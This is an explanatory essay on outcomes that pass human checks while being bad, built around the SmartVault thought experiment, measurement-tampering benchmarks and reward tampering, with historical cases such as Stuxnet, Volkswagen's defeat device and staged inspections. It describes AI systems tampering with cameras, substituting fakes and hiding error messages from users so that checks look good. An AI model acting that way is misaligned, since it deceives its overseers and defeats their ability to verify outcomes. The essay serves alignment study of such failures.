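# Outcomes That Pass Every Human Check but Are Bad: Tampered Sensors, Faked Evidence and What Humans Value

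## How an outcome can look right and be wrong

People learn whether an outcome is good through checks such as a glance at a screen, an auditor's letter or a laboratory test. A check can show a good outcome when the real one is bad, either because an instrument is faulty or because a person or machine has faked the result. Such cases matter in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because developers often train and steer these systems by what people observe. A system can then succeed by producing the right observations without the right outcome. Philosophers consider the same cases when they ask whether a person's life can go badly in ways the person never notices.

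A common starting point in the alignment literature is SmartVault, a thought experiment about a diamond. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment theory.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that holds a diamond and a vast number of sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room). The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to combine the actuators to stop a skilled thief, so the owner has an AI operate them.

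The AI is built around a trained predictor, which takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show if the AI performs those actions. People watch predicted videos and rate them. Another model learns to reproduce their ratings, so that nobody has to watch every video. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted video is rated highest.

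Some action sequences are simple enough for the owner to follow, but many are far too complicated, so people rate the predicted videos instead. For the complicated sequences, the video is all the owner has to go on. The design is attractive because it can use plans that no human could have devised. Christiano and colleagues worry that choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results may turn out to be very effective, in which case someone will probably build systems that do it.

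Suppose now that the search turns up three plans, each of which ends with a video of a diamond on its pedestal.

| What the plan does | Where the diamond is | Predicted video | Rating from the video alone | "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the robbery | On the pedestal | Diamond on pedestal | Good | Yes |
| Leaves a fake in the diamond's place | Gone | Diamond on pedestal | Good | No |
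| Tampers with the camera | Gone | Diamond on pedestal | Good | No |

The raters see the same thing each time, so their ratings cannot differ, and nothing in the search favours the plan that keeps the diamond. If the owner had a truthful answer to the question in the last column, they would reject two of the plans without needing to understand how either worked.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, rebuilt the vault as short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts out containing a Diamond object. Code for a "robber" and a "protector" changes the list, and the program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and the text the vault prints to describe its contents. The diamond is safe if and only if a Diamond object remains in the list at the end. In one program, the robber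 replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, and the protector overwrites the vault's methods so that they always return a diamond's shine and description. All three measurements come out positive even though the diamond is gone. The paper calls this a fake positive, and uses "real positive" for cases where the diamond is still there. The program combines both of the vault owner's problems, because the hardness check correctly measures a decoy and the other two checks no longer measure anything. Unlike the vault owner, the researchers can tell exactly what the true outcome is, because the whole example is a few lines of code.

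### From the state of the world to the reward

Several steps lie between the diamond and the number that the AI tries to make large:

state → sensor → observation → belief → judgement → reward

The state is how the world is, whether or not anyone observes it. In this example, the diamond is either on the pedestal or in a robber's bag. A sensor is anything that responds to the state and passes information on. The camera is a sensor, and Christiano and colleagues also count a person who visits the vault and writes a report. The observation is what reaches the owner, here the video on the screen. The video can differ from what the camera recorded, because the data on the screen may not come from the camera.

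Belief is what the owner concludes from the observation. It is a separate link because the same observation can support different conclusions. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A screen without errors may mean that the assistant left the system untouched, or that an installation failed and the assistant hid the message. A user who assumes that a clean screen means nothing failed will reward the hiding. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) goes further and models the evaluator's belief as a list of how strongly the evaluator takes each feature to be present in the AI's behaviour.

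Judgement is the owner's assessment of how good the believed situation is. An owner who believes that the diamond is safe judges that all is well, and that judgement may be sound given the belief. Reward is the number that a learning or planning process works to increase. In the vault, it is the output of the model that imitates human ratings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task that people have in mind, from the observed reward, which the system actually receives.

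Lang and colleagues put the chain into mathematics. Write s for a sequence of states, o for the observations it produces, G(s) for how good the sequence really is by the human's own standards, and B(s | o) for the probability that the human gives to s after seeing o. The human then values what they see at

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

where the sum runs over all the state sequences that might have occurred. Asked to compare two sets of observations, the human prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the human responds to differences.

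In the vault example, suppose a safe diamond is worth 1 and a lost one 0, and an owner who sees a diamond on the screen is 95% sure it is safe. The judged value is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 for all three plans in the table, although their true values are 1, 0 and 0. When the owner compares the honest plan with the theft, the difference in judged value is zero, so the probability of choosing the honest plan is σ(0), or one half. Suspicion does not help by itself, because an owner who trusts the video only 60% judges all three plans to be worth 0.60 and is no better able to rank them.

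From here on, tampering means making a check report a good outcome without bringing that outcome about. The fake diamond therefore counts as tampering, as the doctored camera does, even though the camera filming the fake works exactly as its makers intended. Everitt and colleagues explain why a definition should not depend on whether the device works. If an agent puts a picture in front of a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the relation between the observation and the features of the world that matter for the task has changed. They call it tampering when an agent pushes that relation outside its intended range. Some variation is harmless, as when a robot turns its head and sees something else. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

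The later links can also break. An agent might leave every observation accurate but rewrite the program that converts observations into reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a simulated world to study this sort of interference. The reward is stored as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can walk over and push them. Standard treatments of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, assume that feedback always arrives intact. Kumar and colleagues argue that outside a simulator the agent and the feedback mechanism, including any human supervisor, are causally connected, so the agent's actions can influence the feedback. They also grant that tampering is hard to define precisely, even when particular cases seem clear.

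A bad outcome can earn a high reward without any tampering. If the owner carelessly gave the top score to any video that showed a closed door, the AI could close the door and let the diamond be stolen. The checks would all be accurate, but the owner would have judged the outcome badly.

### World models and latent variables

To predict what the camera will show after an elaborate plan, the SmartVault's predictor needs some account of the room, the devices in it and how they affect one another, not just a library of videos. In other words, it needs a world model, which is an agent's internal account of what exists and what causes what, used to predict observations. Usage varies, but recent definitions overlap a good deal. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes an internal model of how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on the agent's actions. *A Definition and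 Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, stresses that the true state is generally hidden, so an agent needs a belief about it and a way to update that belief as observations come in.

A latent variable is a quantity in a world model that the agent infers and never directly observes. In the vault, the video frames are observed and the diamond's position is latent. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Its variables might include "Is the diamond in the room?" or the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor takes the earlier video and the planned actions as given, works out probabilities for the other variables, and reads off the later video. The latent variables are therefore more than a compact encoding of the picture. *Latent State Design for World Models under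 Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the latent state as standing for the model's account of the environment.

So a good predictor probably contains the information the owner lacks. If a plan ends with a tampered camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts what that camera will show, its calculations must include the tampering somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a trained model to report such facts when people cannot check them. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, restates the aim as separating predictions in which the diamond really remains from those in which it only appears to.

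The owner also has a world model, which may divide things up differently from the predictor's. The owner might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes learning to map between the two models as the core difficulty. A module trained to answer questions might translate the predictor's account into the owner's terms (a direct translator), or it might answer as a person would after watching the video (a human simulator).

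The vault's basic design is now more than a toy example. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that robotics researchers use learned models to predict the results of candidate actions and choose among them. Most of the models it surveys predict video. Researchers in that field already worry that realistic video may be wrong, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that visual plausibility does not show that a model has captured the effects of a robot's actions. The SmartVault has a different problem, which better prediction does not fix. Its predicted video matches exactly what the camera will show, but that video leaves out the fact that matters.

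### Three senses of "cannot tell apart"

The claim that the owner cannot tell the safe diamond from the stolen one can mean at least three things, and it matters a good deal which is meant.

On the weakest reading, the owner cannot tell the difference with the checks now in use. Two states are observationally indistinguishable under a stated set of checks when those checks give the same observations for both, but another check may distinguish them. A jeweller with a magnifying glass might identify a glass copy in a minute. In the Python vault, a rock as hard as a diamond passes the hardness test, but the other measurements will reveal the difference unless someone has also tampered with them.

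A much stronger claim is that no investigation people could carry out would tell the two states apart. Christiano and colleagues consider an owner who keeps adding sensors, with many cameras watching one another and attentive people watching the cameras. They think this is sensible but may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also object that the owner should not need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. An investigation can fail because the fake matches the diamond in every respect that the tests measure. It can also fail because the AI blocks the test or forges the result, in which case the fake could be poor or the pedestal could be bare. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues describe, the AI incapacitates the human inspectors and writes their report.

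The remaining reading concerns concepts rather than detection. People might lack the concepts to say, or even understand, how two states differ. In the vault case, the owner may have no hope of following the steps by which the diamond disappeared, but understands perfectly well what it means for the diamond to be stolen. Whether it was stolen is a human-drawable distinction, meaning one that people can state and understand in their own concepts, whether or not they can detect it in a given case. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that explains influenza by viruses, with overseers who explain it by miasma, or bad air. If two different viruses caused two outbreaks, those overseers could not ask a question that picked out the difference. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and consider only what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already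 understand and that have an unambiguous answer.

A person can have a concept without being able to detect every instance of it. The vault owner knows what theft is but has no means of detecting this one. A person can also detect a difference without having a concept of it. Someone might own an instrument that reads 3 in one state and 7 in another, and have no idea how the states differ except that the needle moves. A missing concept is also different from a vague one. Christiano and colleagues contrast a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake with one who replaces its atoms one at a time, with new carbon atoms, over many years. The owner could understand every step of the slow replacement and still be unsure whether to call it robbery.

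The vault's owner may have wanted a diamond that stays where it is, a video of a diamond, or the belief that the diamond is safe. In ordinary life these mostly occur together, so nobody has to choose among them. One open question is which of them people value when they don't occur together. Another is what a capable system will do when its reward depends on the state only through what people observe, and the state can differ from what they observe.

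## Faked readings that passed the checks in use

People have faced the vault owner's problem in a uranium plant, in emissions laboratories, in the supply of baby milk and blood thinners, in a Nazi ghetto and on a video call. Each time, they relied on a check, and somebody made the result look reassuring while the actual outcome was bad. Humans planned all of these deceptions, so the cases are weak evidence about what an AI system would try to do. They are better evidence about how checks fail, because investigators later worked out how most of the false readings were produced. The cases below begin with false signals inside a machine and end with people who trusted their own eyes and ears.

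### Stuxnet: a replaced signal

Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, whose rotors normally spin at 63,000 revolutions per minute. The model used there broke often. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), based on three years of research by an industrial-security consultant, describes the protection system that kept the plant running anyway. If a centrifuge vibrated, valves cut it off from the rest of its cascade, a linked group of 164 machines. Losing several machines in the same part of a cascade raised the gas pressure, which put more stress on the others. A sensor therefore measured the gas pressure, and an exhaust valve opened whenever the pressure rose above a set level. Operators followed the process on screens in the control room.

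Stuxnet was malware that attacked the plant's controllers, the small computers that run its valves and motors. The earlier of its two attacks placed malicious code between the sensors and the controller's normal program. Most of the time the code passed signals along unchanged. When a rare combination of conditions arose, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop for as long as the attack lasted. The screens showed normal operation, and the alarm software received the same old values. The normal program also kept running on them, but its commands no longer reached the valves. Meanwhile, the malware closed the valves that let gas out of the cascade, and the pressure rose as gas kept flowing in.

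The exhaust valves could still have released the pressure. Separate pressure controllers, with their own sensors, controlled these valves. Langner believes, though he is not certain, that the attackers changed the calibration of those sensors so that the controllers read any pressure as normal. If so, the attack falsified readings at two points, with the pressure controllers misreading a real signal and the control room receiving a recording.

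The attackers seem to have wanted to wear the centrifuges out rather than destroy them at once. If the gas had solidified, it would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. The malware monitored the centrifuges closely, and Langner infers that it was meant to stop before the gas solidified and leave the rotors to break early. Broken centrifuges were common at Natanz, and official press photographs from 2008 show some as grey dots on the screens. The staff therefore had a ready explanation for the damage even when they could see it.

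In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method. The new version of Stuxnet drove the rotors up to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them to 120 and brought them back up to speed over 50 minutes, taking them through speeds at which they shake and can crack. Communications of the ACM says the replay kept the operators from noticing the worm's destructive actions, but Langner says that only the earlier attack used it and calls the belief that both did a common misconception. During the speed attack the malware suspended the normal program, so nothing updated the stored speed values. Any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the last normal figure, which would have looked right because rotor speed is supposed to be constant.

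How much harm Stuxnet did is unclear. Langner notes that there is no information on how many controllers it infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* identifies a major problem in one module of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010, which directly affected at least 11 cascades. It also cites officials who put normal failures at up to 10% a year. If Stuxnet was responsible, the dates fit the speed attack better than the replay. The replay, though the best-known part of the deception, may have concealed little damage, or damage that nobody has been able to distinguish from normal failures.

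The plant's instruments did not reveal Stuxnet. In 2007, somebody submitted a sample of the early version to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, but no anti-virus company understood it. Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* likewise reports that nobody knew at the time what the sample did or how dangerous it was. The early version had gone unrecognised for about three years when, in 2010, a small Belarusian company, VirusBlokAda, came across the later version, which spread between computers using conspicuous Windows exploits and stolen digital certificates.

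### Volkswagen: a device that recognises the test

At Natanz, the false values entered after the sensor had taken its reading. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their tests with the measuring equipment working correctly. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and manufacturers must certify that their cars meet federal limits on pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx). A laboratory can measure the NOx in a car's exhaust accurately, but regulators want to know what the car emits on the road. The laboratory measurement is a reliable guide to that only if the car behaves in roughly the same way in both places.

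The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only then. The cars met the NOx standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the amount it allowed. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service, puts road emissions at 10 to 40 times the standard and reports that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles.

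The equivalent in the vault would be a thief who returns the diamond whenever the owner looks and takes it away again afterwards. The camera would work and the diamond on the pedestal would be genuine, but the owner would be wrong to conclude from seeing it there that it was safe. Likewise, a more accurate exhaust analyser would not have helped the regulators, because the exhaust in the laboratory really was clean.

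The deception lasted about seven years and covered cars from model years 2009 to 2015. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that roughly 482,000 of them had been sold in the United States since 2008. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The extra NOx contributes to smog, which doctors link to asthma attacks and other illness. But the cars were not dangerous to their drivers, and nobody could have traced a particular asthma attack to a particular car. Harm of this kind is hard to notice, and public complaints did not expose the software.

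In 2014, independent measurements cast doubt on what Volkswagen's cars emitted in use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The measurements came from a West Virginia University team and its partner, the International Council on Clean Transportation. The team found raised NOx both in older models and in newer ones with a different exhaust treatment. Federal and Californian regulators then uncovered software that lowered emissions only under test. A week after notifying Volkswagen of the violations, the EPA told manufacturers by letter that it was adding evaluations designed to look for defeat devices, the legal term for such software. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reproduces the letter. More tests of the old kind would have added little, because such software can pass any test it recognises.

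### Melamine and heparin: substances that satisfy the assay

Food and drug testing often relies on a substitute for the thing of interest. Laboratories commonly estimate the protein in milk by measuring nitrogen, because protein contains nitrogen in a fairly steady proportion. Milk protein is a little under 16% nitrogen by weight, so the laboratory multiplies the nitrogen it finds by about 6.38:

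apparent protein = 6.38 × (nitrogen from protein + nitrogen from anything else)

The calculation works as long as the second term is close to zero. Melamine, an industrial chemical used in laminates and plastics, makes that term large. It is about two thirds nitrogen by weight, so each gram registers as more than four grams of protein. *Chronicle of a Health Crisis* (Tillett, 2009) describes how people deliberately added melamine to raw milk in China in 2007 and 2008. Some of that milk went into powdered infant formula.

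The nitrogen test measured nitrogen correctly, and nobody had to tamper with the laboratory's equipment. Infant formula from the Sanlu Group, the producer at the centre of the scandal, contained up to 2,563 milligrams of melamine per kilogram. By the equation above, that much melamine makes a kilogram of powder appear to contain about 11 grams more protein than it does. The authorities later set a limit of 1 milligram per kilogram for infant formula.

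Nobody knows when the adulteration began. *The Melamine Incident* reports that companies apparently received complaints about sick babies with discoloured urine as early as December 2007, and that the first child died on 1 May 2008. The *Shanghai Daily* reported on 14 infants with kidney stones on 9 September 2008. Chinese authorities then seized over 2,000 tons of milk powder from a Sanlu warehouse, recalled about 9,000 tons more, and found contaminated formula from 22 manufacturers. A World Health Organization report, cited in *Long-term follow-up of nephrotoxicity in rats administered both melamine and cyanuric acid*, put the number of affected infants at 294,000. Urinary stones are rare at that age, which helps explain why a cluster of cases stood out.

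Chemists could have found the melamine at any time if they had tested for it. *Occurrence of 5-Hydroxymethylfurfural, Acrylamide, 3-Monochloro-1,2-Propanoldiol and Melamine in Infant Formulas* reports that positive samples of formula tested after the outbreak contained 118 to 4,700 milligrams per kilogram. The same trick had already been used in American pet food, where the melamine made cats and dogs ill. Inspectors of baby formula were still relying on a nitrogen count that could not distinguish melamine from protein.

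Manufacturers extract heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, mainly from pig intestines. For a long time the main quality control was a clotting test, which compared a sample's effect on blood with that of a known standard. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* identifies the flaw as the assumption that a contaminated sample would be weaker and therefore fail.

The assumption is reasonable for most impurities. Suppose a fifth of a batch is something other than heparin. If that material has no effect on clotting, the batch has 80% of the expected potency. If it works half as well as heparin, the potency is 90%, and if it works equally well, the test cannot detect it. Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered sugar compound, also slows clotting. In 2007 and 2008 it entered the drug supply and got past the potency test.

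The compound also has an effect that the clotting test does not measure. According to *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate*, it sets off a chain of reactions that produces bradykinin, a substance that widens blood vessels, and blood pressure can then drop sharply. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* gives more than 100 deaths in North America, while *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious adverse events. Far more people received the contaminated drug than fell ill from it. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, think it likely that millions of American patients received it.

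Harm to patients again exposed the problem. *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization* reports that American health authorities received reports in 2008 of severe reactions in people on dialysis. Recalls followed in the United States and then in Europe, and by June chemists had identified the contaminant. Several laboratories had to combine methods to identify it, including nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which reveals a molecule's structure from how its atomic nuclei respond in a magnetic field. The compound does not occur in nature, so investigators concluded that somebody had added it on purpose. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* later found similar contaminants in raw heparin, which places the adulteration early in production, before final purification. The American standard for heparin now requires NMR and a second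 chemical test, as *Quantitative Analysis of Impurities in Unfractionated Heparin of Bovine Origin* reports.

### Theresienstadt: a staged scene

A human inspector seems harder to fool than a chemical test, because an inspector can look around, ask questions and become suspicious. On 23 June 1944 Maurice Rossel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and two Danish officials visited Theresienstadt to see how the prisoners lived. Theresienstadt was a ghetto and transit camp in German-occupied Bohemia from which the Nazis deported Jews to Auschwitz and other killing centres. The SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the ghetto, wanted the delegates to say that reports of mass murder were false.

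The Germans let Rossel in only after 22 months of negotiation and five postponements, according to *What did he really see?* (Palmieri, 2026), a historian's article on the ICRC's website. During that time the SS made prisoners repair buildings, plant roses in the main square and prepare concerts. According to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, the ghetto had a bank with worthless money and a school that had never held a lesson. The SS also deported 7,503 people to Auschwitz between 16 and 18 May to make the ghetto look less crowded.

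The visit took about eight hours and followed a route the SS had rehearsed. The delegates saw a football match with a cheering crowd, a trial supposedly already under way, and a children's opera. Paul Eppstein, the head of the Jewish council, had to play the town's mayor and give them false statistics about deaths and food rations. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Theresienstadt* notes that he had a bruise under one eye. The delegates could speak to some of the Danish prisoners, but Tarabini Fracapane writes that the Danes received instructions at a roll call the day before and were threatened with deportation if they disclosed the real conditions. Palmieri stresses that Rossel held no private interviews. ICRC delegates normally insisted on these in prisoner-of-war camps, because guards could tidy a camp before an announced visit.

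In his report, Rossel described an acceptable town and claimed that Theresienstadt was a final destination, from which inmates were not normally sent elsewhere. The Danes wrote with more sympathy and restraint, but they did not uncover the deception either.

Historians disagree about what Rossel believed. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the inspectors were deceived, partly because they expected starvation in the streets and armed police, as in the ghettos of occupied Poland. Palmieri argues that Rossel knew the SS had staged the visit. Rossel repeatedly expresses astonishment in the report, for example at food that could not be found in Prague, and he had seen enough prisoner-of-war camps to know how unlikely the scene was. Palmieri also finds hints of protest in Rossel's 38 photographs, five of which show a fire drill, but the photographs seem weak evidence of what he believed.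 Rossel also refused to retract the report when the film-maker Claude Lanzmann interviewed him in 1979, which counts against the view that it was a coded warning.

Palmieri separates the question of whether Rossel recognised the performance from the question of whether he could see what lay behind it. An inspector who is certain that a scene is fake knows it is worthless as evidence but still does not know the truth. The report's readers were in a worse position because, whatever Rossel privately suspected, his report described what the SS had shown him, in the format he had learned for prisoner-of-war camps.

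The Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt* summarises a September 1944 message in which the ICRC said it would not publicise its delegate's impressions, partly because the Germans might use them as propaganda. But it had no better report to replace them. The SS kept showing the embellished ghetto to foreign visitors in the last months of the war. Prisoners who reached Switzerland in February 1945 told people there that the SS had staged Rossel's visit.

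For those who stayed in the ghetto, conditions improved for a while, and one survivor called that summer "the best time we had in Terezín". As with the Volkswagen tests, part of what the visitors saw was real while they were looking. In the autumn the SS deported more than 18,000 people from Theresienstadt to Auschwitz. The historians Miroslav Kárný and Otto Dov Kulka also connect Rossel's report with an earlier massacre. The SS was holding families from Theresienstadt in a camp at Birkenau. Kárný and Kulka argue that the ICRC did not press to visit this camp because the report said nobody was deported onwards from Theresienstadt. On their account, the SS then no longer needed the camp for show, and in July it murdered some 6,500 of the prisoners there.

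### Arup: synthetic colleagues

The SS needed a town and thousands of captive people to stage its scene, but the fraudsters who targeted Arup, a London-based engineering firm, managed with recordings and software. Early in 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the officer and several other colleagues.

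Everyone on the call except the employee was fake. Police told reporters that the fraudsters had used publicly available video and audio to copy real people with deepfake technology, which imitates a person's face or voice, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Arup later confirmed to the Financial Times that fake voices and images were used, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. The employee made 15 transfers worth a total of HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. South China Morning Post reports that Hong Kong police had not seen a fake video conference used this way before.

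The employee had been right to distrust the message, and a video call was a sensible way to check it. Until recently, nobody could have faked a video call with several familiar colleagues. But the call came from the same people who had sent the message, so it was no more independent than a second email. Dezeen reports that the employee discovered the fraud after raising the transfers with the group's headquarters. That check was much cruder, since nobody had to judge a face or a voice, but it worked because the fraudsters did not control the answer.

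### When the harm began, and which fakes come to light

Once people learned the truth in these cases, they dated the harm from the events rather than the discovery, which only corrected their beliefs about an outcome that was already bad. Hong Kong Free Press reports that Arup's money had already gone when the police first heard about the case on 29 January. The EPA made its allegation in September 2015, but it covers cars going back to model year 2009. The infant died on 1 May 2008, months before the newspapers found out about the formula in September.

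Arup is perhaps the purest example. The sick infants and the dialysis patients suffered whether or not anyone knew why, but Arup's finance employee may have felt that everything was in order while the transfers left the firm HK$200 million poorer. Because Arup eventually found out, the case leaves open whether people also care about a difference that nobody ever notices.

In each of these cases, another check that people could have carried out would have exposed the fake. At Natanz, a centrifuge under attack looked the same as one at normal speed on a display of stored speeds, but Langner thinks that staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection. Measuring a Volkswagen's emissions on the road could reveal the cheating, and an NMR test could detect the contaminant in heparin. Private interviews might have exposed the deception at Theresienstadt, if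 the prisoners had dared to speak. These cases don't settle how alike a fake and a genuine outcome can become.

Every known fake is one that somebody eventually exposed, so we can't conclude from the known cases that fakes always come to light. Six exposed cases could come from a world with six such fakes, all of them discovered, or from a world with 600, of which people discover one in a hundred.

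The better fakes may be missing from this list because nobody detected them. The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) maintains that nobody would ever have discovered the earlier, stealthier Stuxnet attack without the cruder one that followed. The second attack still contained the first attack's code, unused, which is how analysts recognised what that code was for. If the attackers had stopped in 2008, people might have blamed the failures at Natanz on unreliable centrifuges.

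Chance played a similar part with heparin. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* describes a Brazilian hospital whose stocks included heparin adulterated with about 5% of the contaminant by weight. None of its patients had an allergic reaction or a sudden fall in blood pressure. The researchers, who found the contaminant by NMR, suspect that it had lost some of its sulfate groups in transport or storage, and with them its ability to trigger the dangerous reaction. If all the adulterated heparin had been like that, no cluster of sick patients would have prompted anyone to look, and it would have kept passing the clotting test. We can't know how many other frauds have gone undetected this way.

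## How alike a fake and the genuine outcome can be

How closely a fake has to match the genuine outcome depends on which checks people may use. There are four limits worth considering, each looser than the one before:

- A fixed set of sensors. People use only what they have already installed, such as the vault's camera.
- Any further investigation. People may also do whatever present methods allow, such as visiting the vault, calling in a jeweller or sending a sample to a laboratory.
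- Any investigation with feasible computing power. People may also use instruments and tests that nobody has invented yet, as long as the calculations finish in a realistic time.
- Any physically possible investigation. Only the laws of physics limit what people can measure, and they have unlimited computing power.

A fake that passes under one limit on checking also passes under every stricter limit, but may fail under a looser one. Carmichael numbers are a similar case in mathematics. They pass a common quick test for primes without being prime, but fail other tests that are nearly as quick.

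### From a false data feed to controlled neurons

Christiano and colleagues imagine a powerful AI that is supposed to keep people safe, and cameras that show those people living ordinary lives. They then list other ways the cameras could show the same pictures. The table shows five of these fakes in their original order. The checks beside them are illustrative.

| What is really there | A check it could pass | A check that could expose it |
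|---|---|---|
| A screen whose data do not come from the camera | Watching the screen | Covering the lens to see if the screen goes dark |
| A working camera that points at a moving picture of people | Covering the lens | Walking into the room |
| Automata that look like people | Walking into the room | A medical examination |
| Actors with training in looking happy | A medical examination | Comparing fingerprints with old records |
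| The original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons | Comparing fingerprints | Examining the neurons |

The fake in each row is exposed by a check that the next fake could pass. The deeper fakes also take more work. A false data feed only has to put the right picture on a screen, while an automaton has to look right from every side, feel warm to the touch and answer when spoken to.

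Christiano and colleagues stress that a faked outcome looks normal only if someone does extra work to make it look that way, whereas real people look like themselves without anyone arranging it. A video played in front of a camera could show almost anything, so someone has to make it show people going about their business. Similarly, a person whose neurons are under outside control could behave in all sorts of strange ways, so whoever controls them has to imitate the person's usual behaviour.

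The order is not strict. A private conversation might make an actor break down, while an automaton would keep to its script. A faker also needs to go only as far down the list as the checks require. The melamine in the milk, for example, only had to supply nitrogen.

The deeper fakes also contain more of the genuine outcome, so the inspector has fewer differences to find. The actors are at least human, and in the last row the right people are in the right place.

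### How much an observation can reveal

Suppose that the vault's owner may use only the camera. Let P(o) be the probability of seeing observation o when the diamond is safe, and Q(o) the probability of seeing it when somebody has tampered with the vault. The total variation distance between the two is

TV = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|,

where the sum runs over all possible observations. TV is 0 if both states give every observation with the same probability. It is 1 if no observation can occur in both.

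TV fixes how well anybody can guess the state. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether the diamond is safe, and the owner then sees one observation. The owner's best method is to guess whichever state makes that observation more probable, which succeeds with probability ½ Σ max(P(o), Q(o)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them, so the total comes to

best chance of guessing correctly = (1 + TV) / 2.

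*The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes* (2012) gives the same formula for guessing which of two sources a black box has sampled from.

For example, suppose the camera catches a glint in 60% of its pictures of the real diamond and 50% of its pictures of a fake. TV is then ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. An owner who guesses "real" after seeing a glint and "fake" otherwise will be right 55% of the time, and no other method of guessing from a single picture can do better.

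More pictures help if each is independent of the others, but a thousand copies of one doctored picture give no more information than a single copy. If the owner counts glints and guesses "real" when more than 55% of the pictures have one, the owner will be right about 84% of the time with 100 independent pictures and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,000. According to *A game of quantum advantage* (2020), the sufficient number of samples grows as 1/TV², so if TV is halved, about four times as many will be enough. If TV is exactly 0, no number of independent pictures will help.

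The (1 + TV)/2 formula assumes that tampering is as likely as not. In practice it may be much rarer, and the owner needs Bayes' rule to combine its rarity with what the camera shows. Suppose that the owner puts the chance of tampering at 1%. A good picture appears with probability 0.95 if the diamond is safe, because the camera sometimes fails, and with probability 0.5 after tampering, because the tamperer is clumsy. When a good picture appears, the chance of tampering becomes

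(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.005 / 0.9455 ≈ 0.53%.

The good picture has roughly halved the owner's suspicion of tampering. A bad picture would have raised it to 0.005 / 0.0545, or about 9%, and a camera fault would still have been the more likely explanation.

If a better tamperer produces a good picture 95% of the time, as often as the camera does when the diamond is safe, the chance of tampering stays at 1% whatever the camera shows. If the tamperer never fails, a good picture raises that chance slightly, to 1.05%, because tampering then produces good pictures more often than an untampered camera, which sometimes breaks down.

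How much a good picture should reassure the owner depends on how often tampering fails to produce one. The owner has to estimate this, and known cases are a poor guide because they may not include the best fakes.

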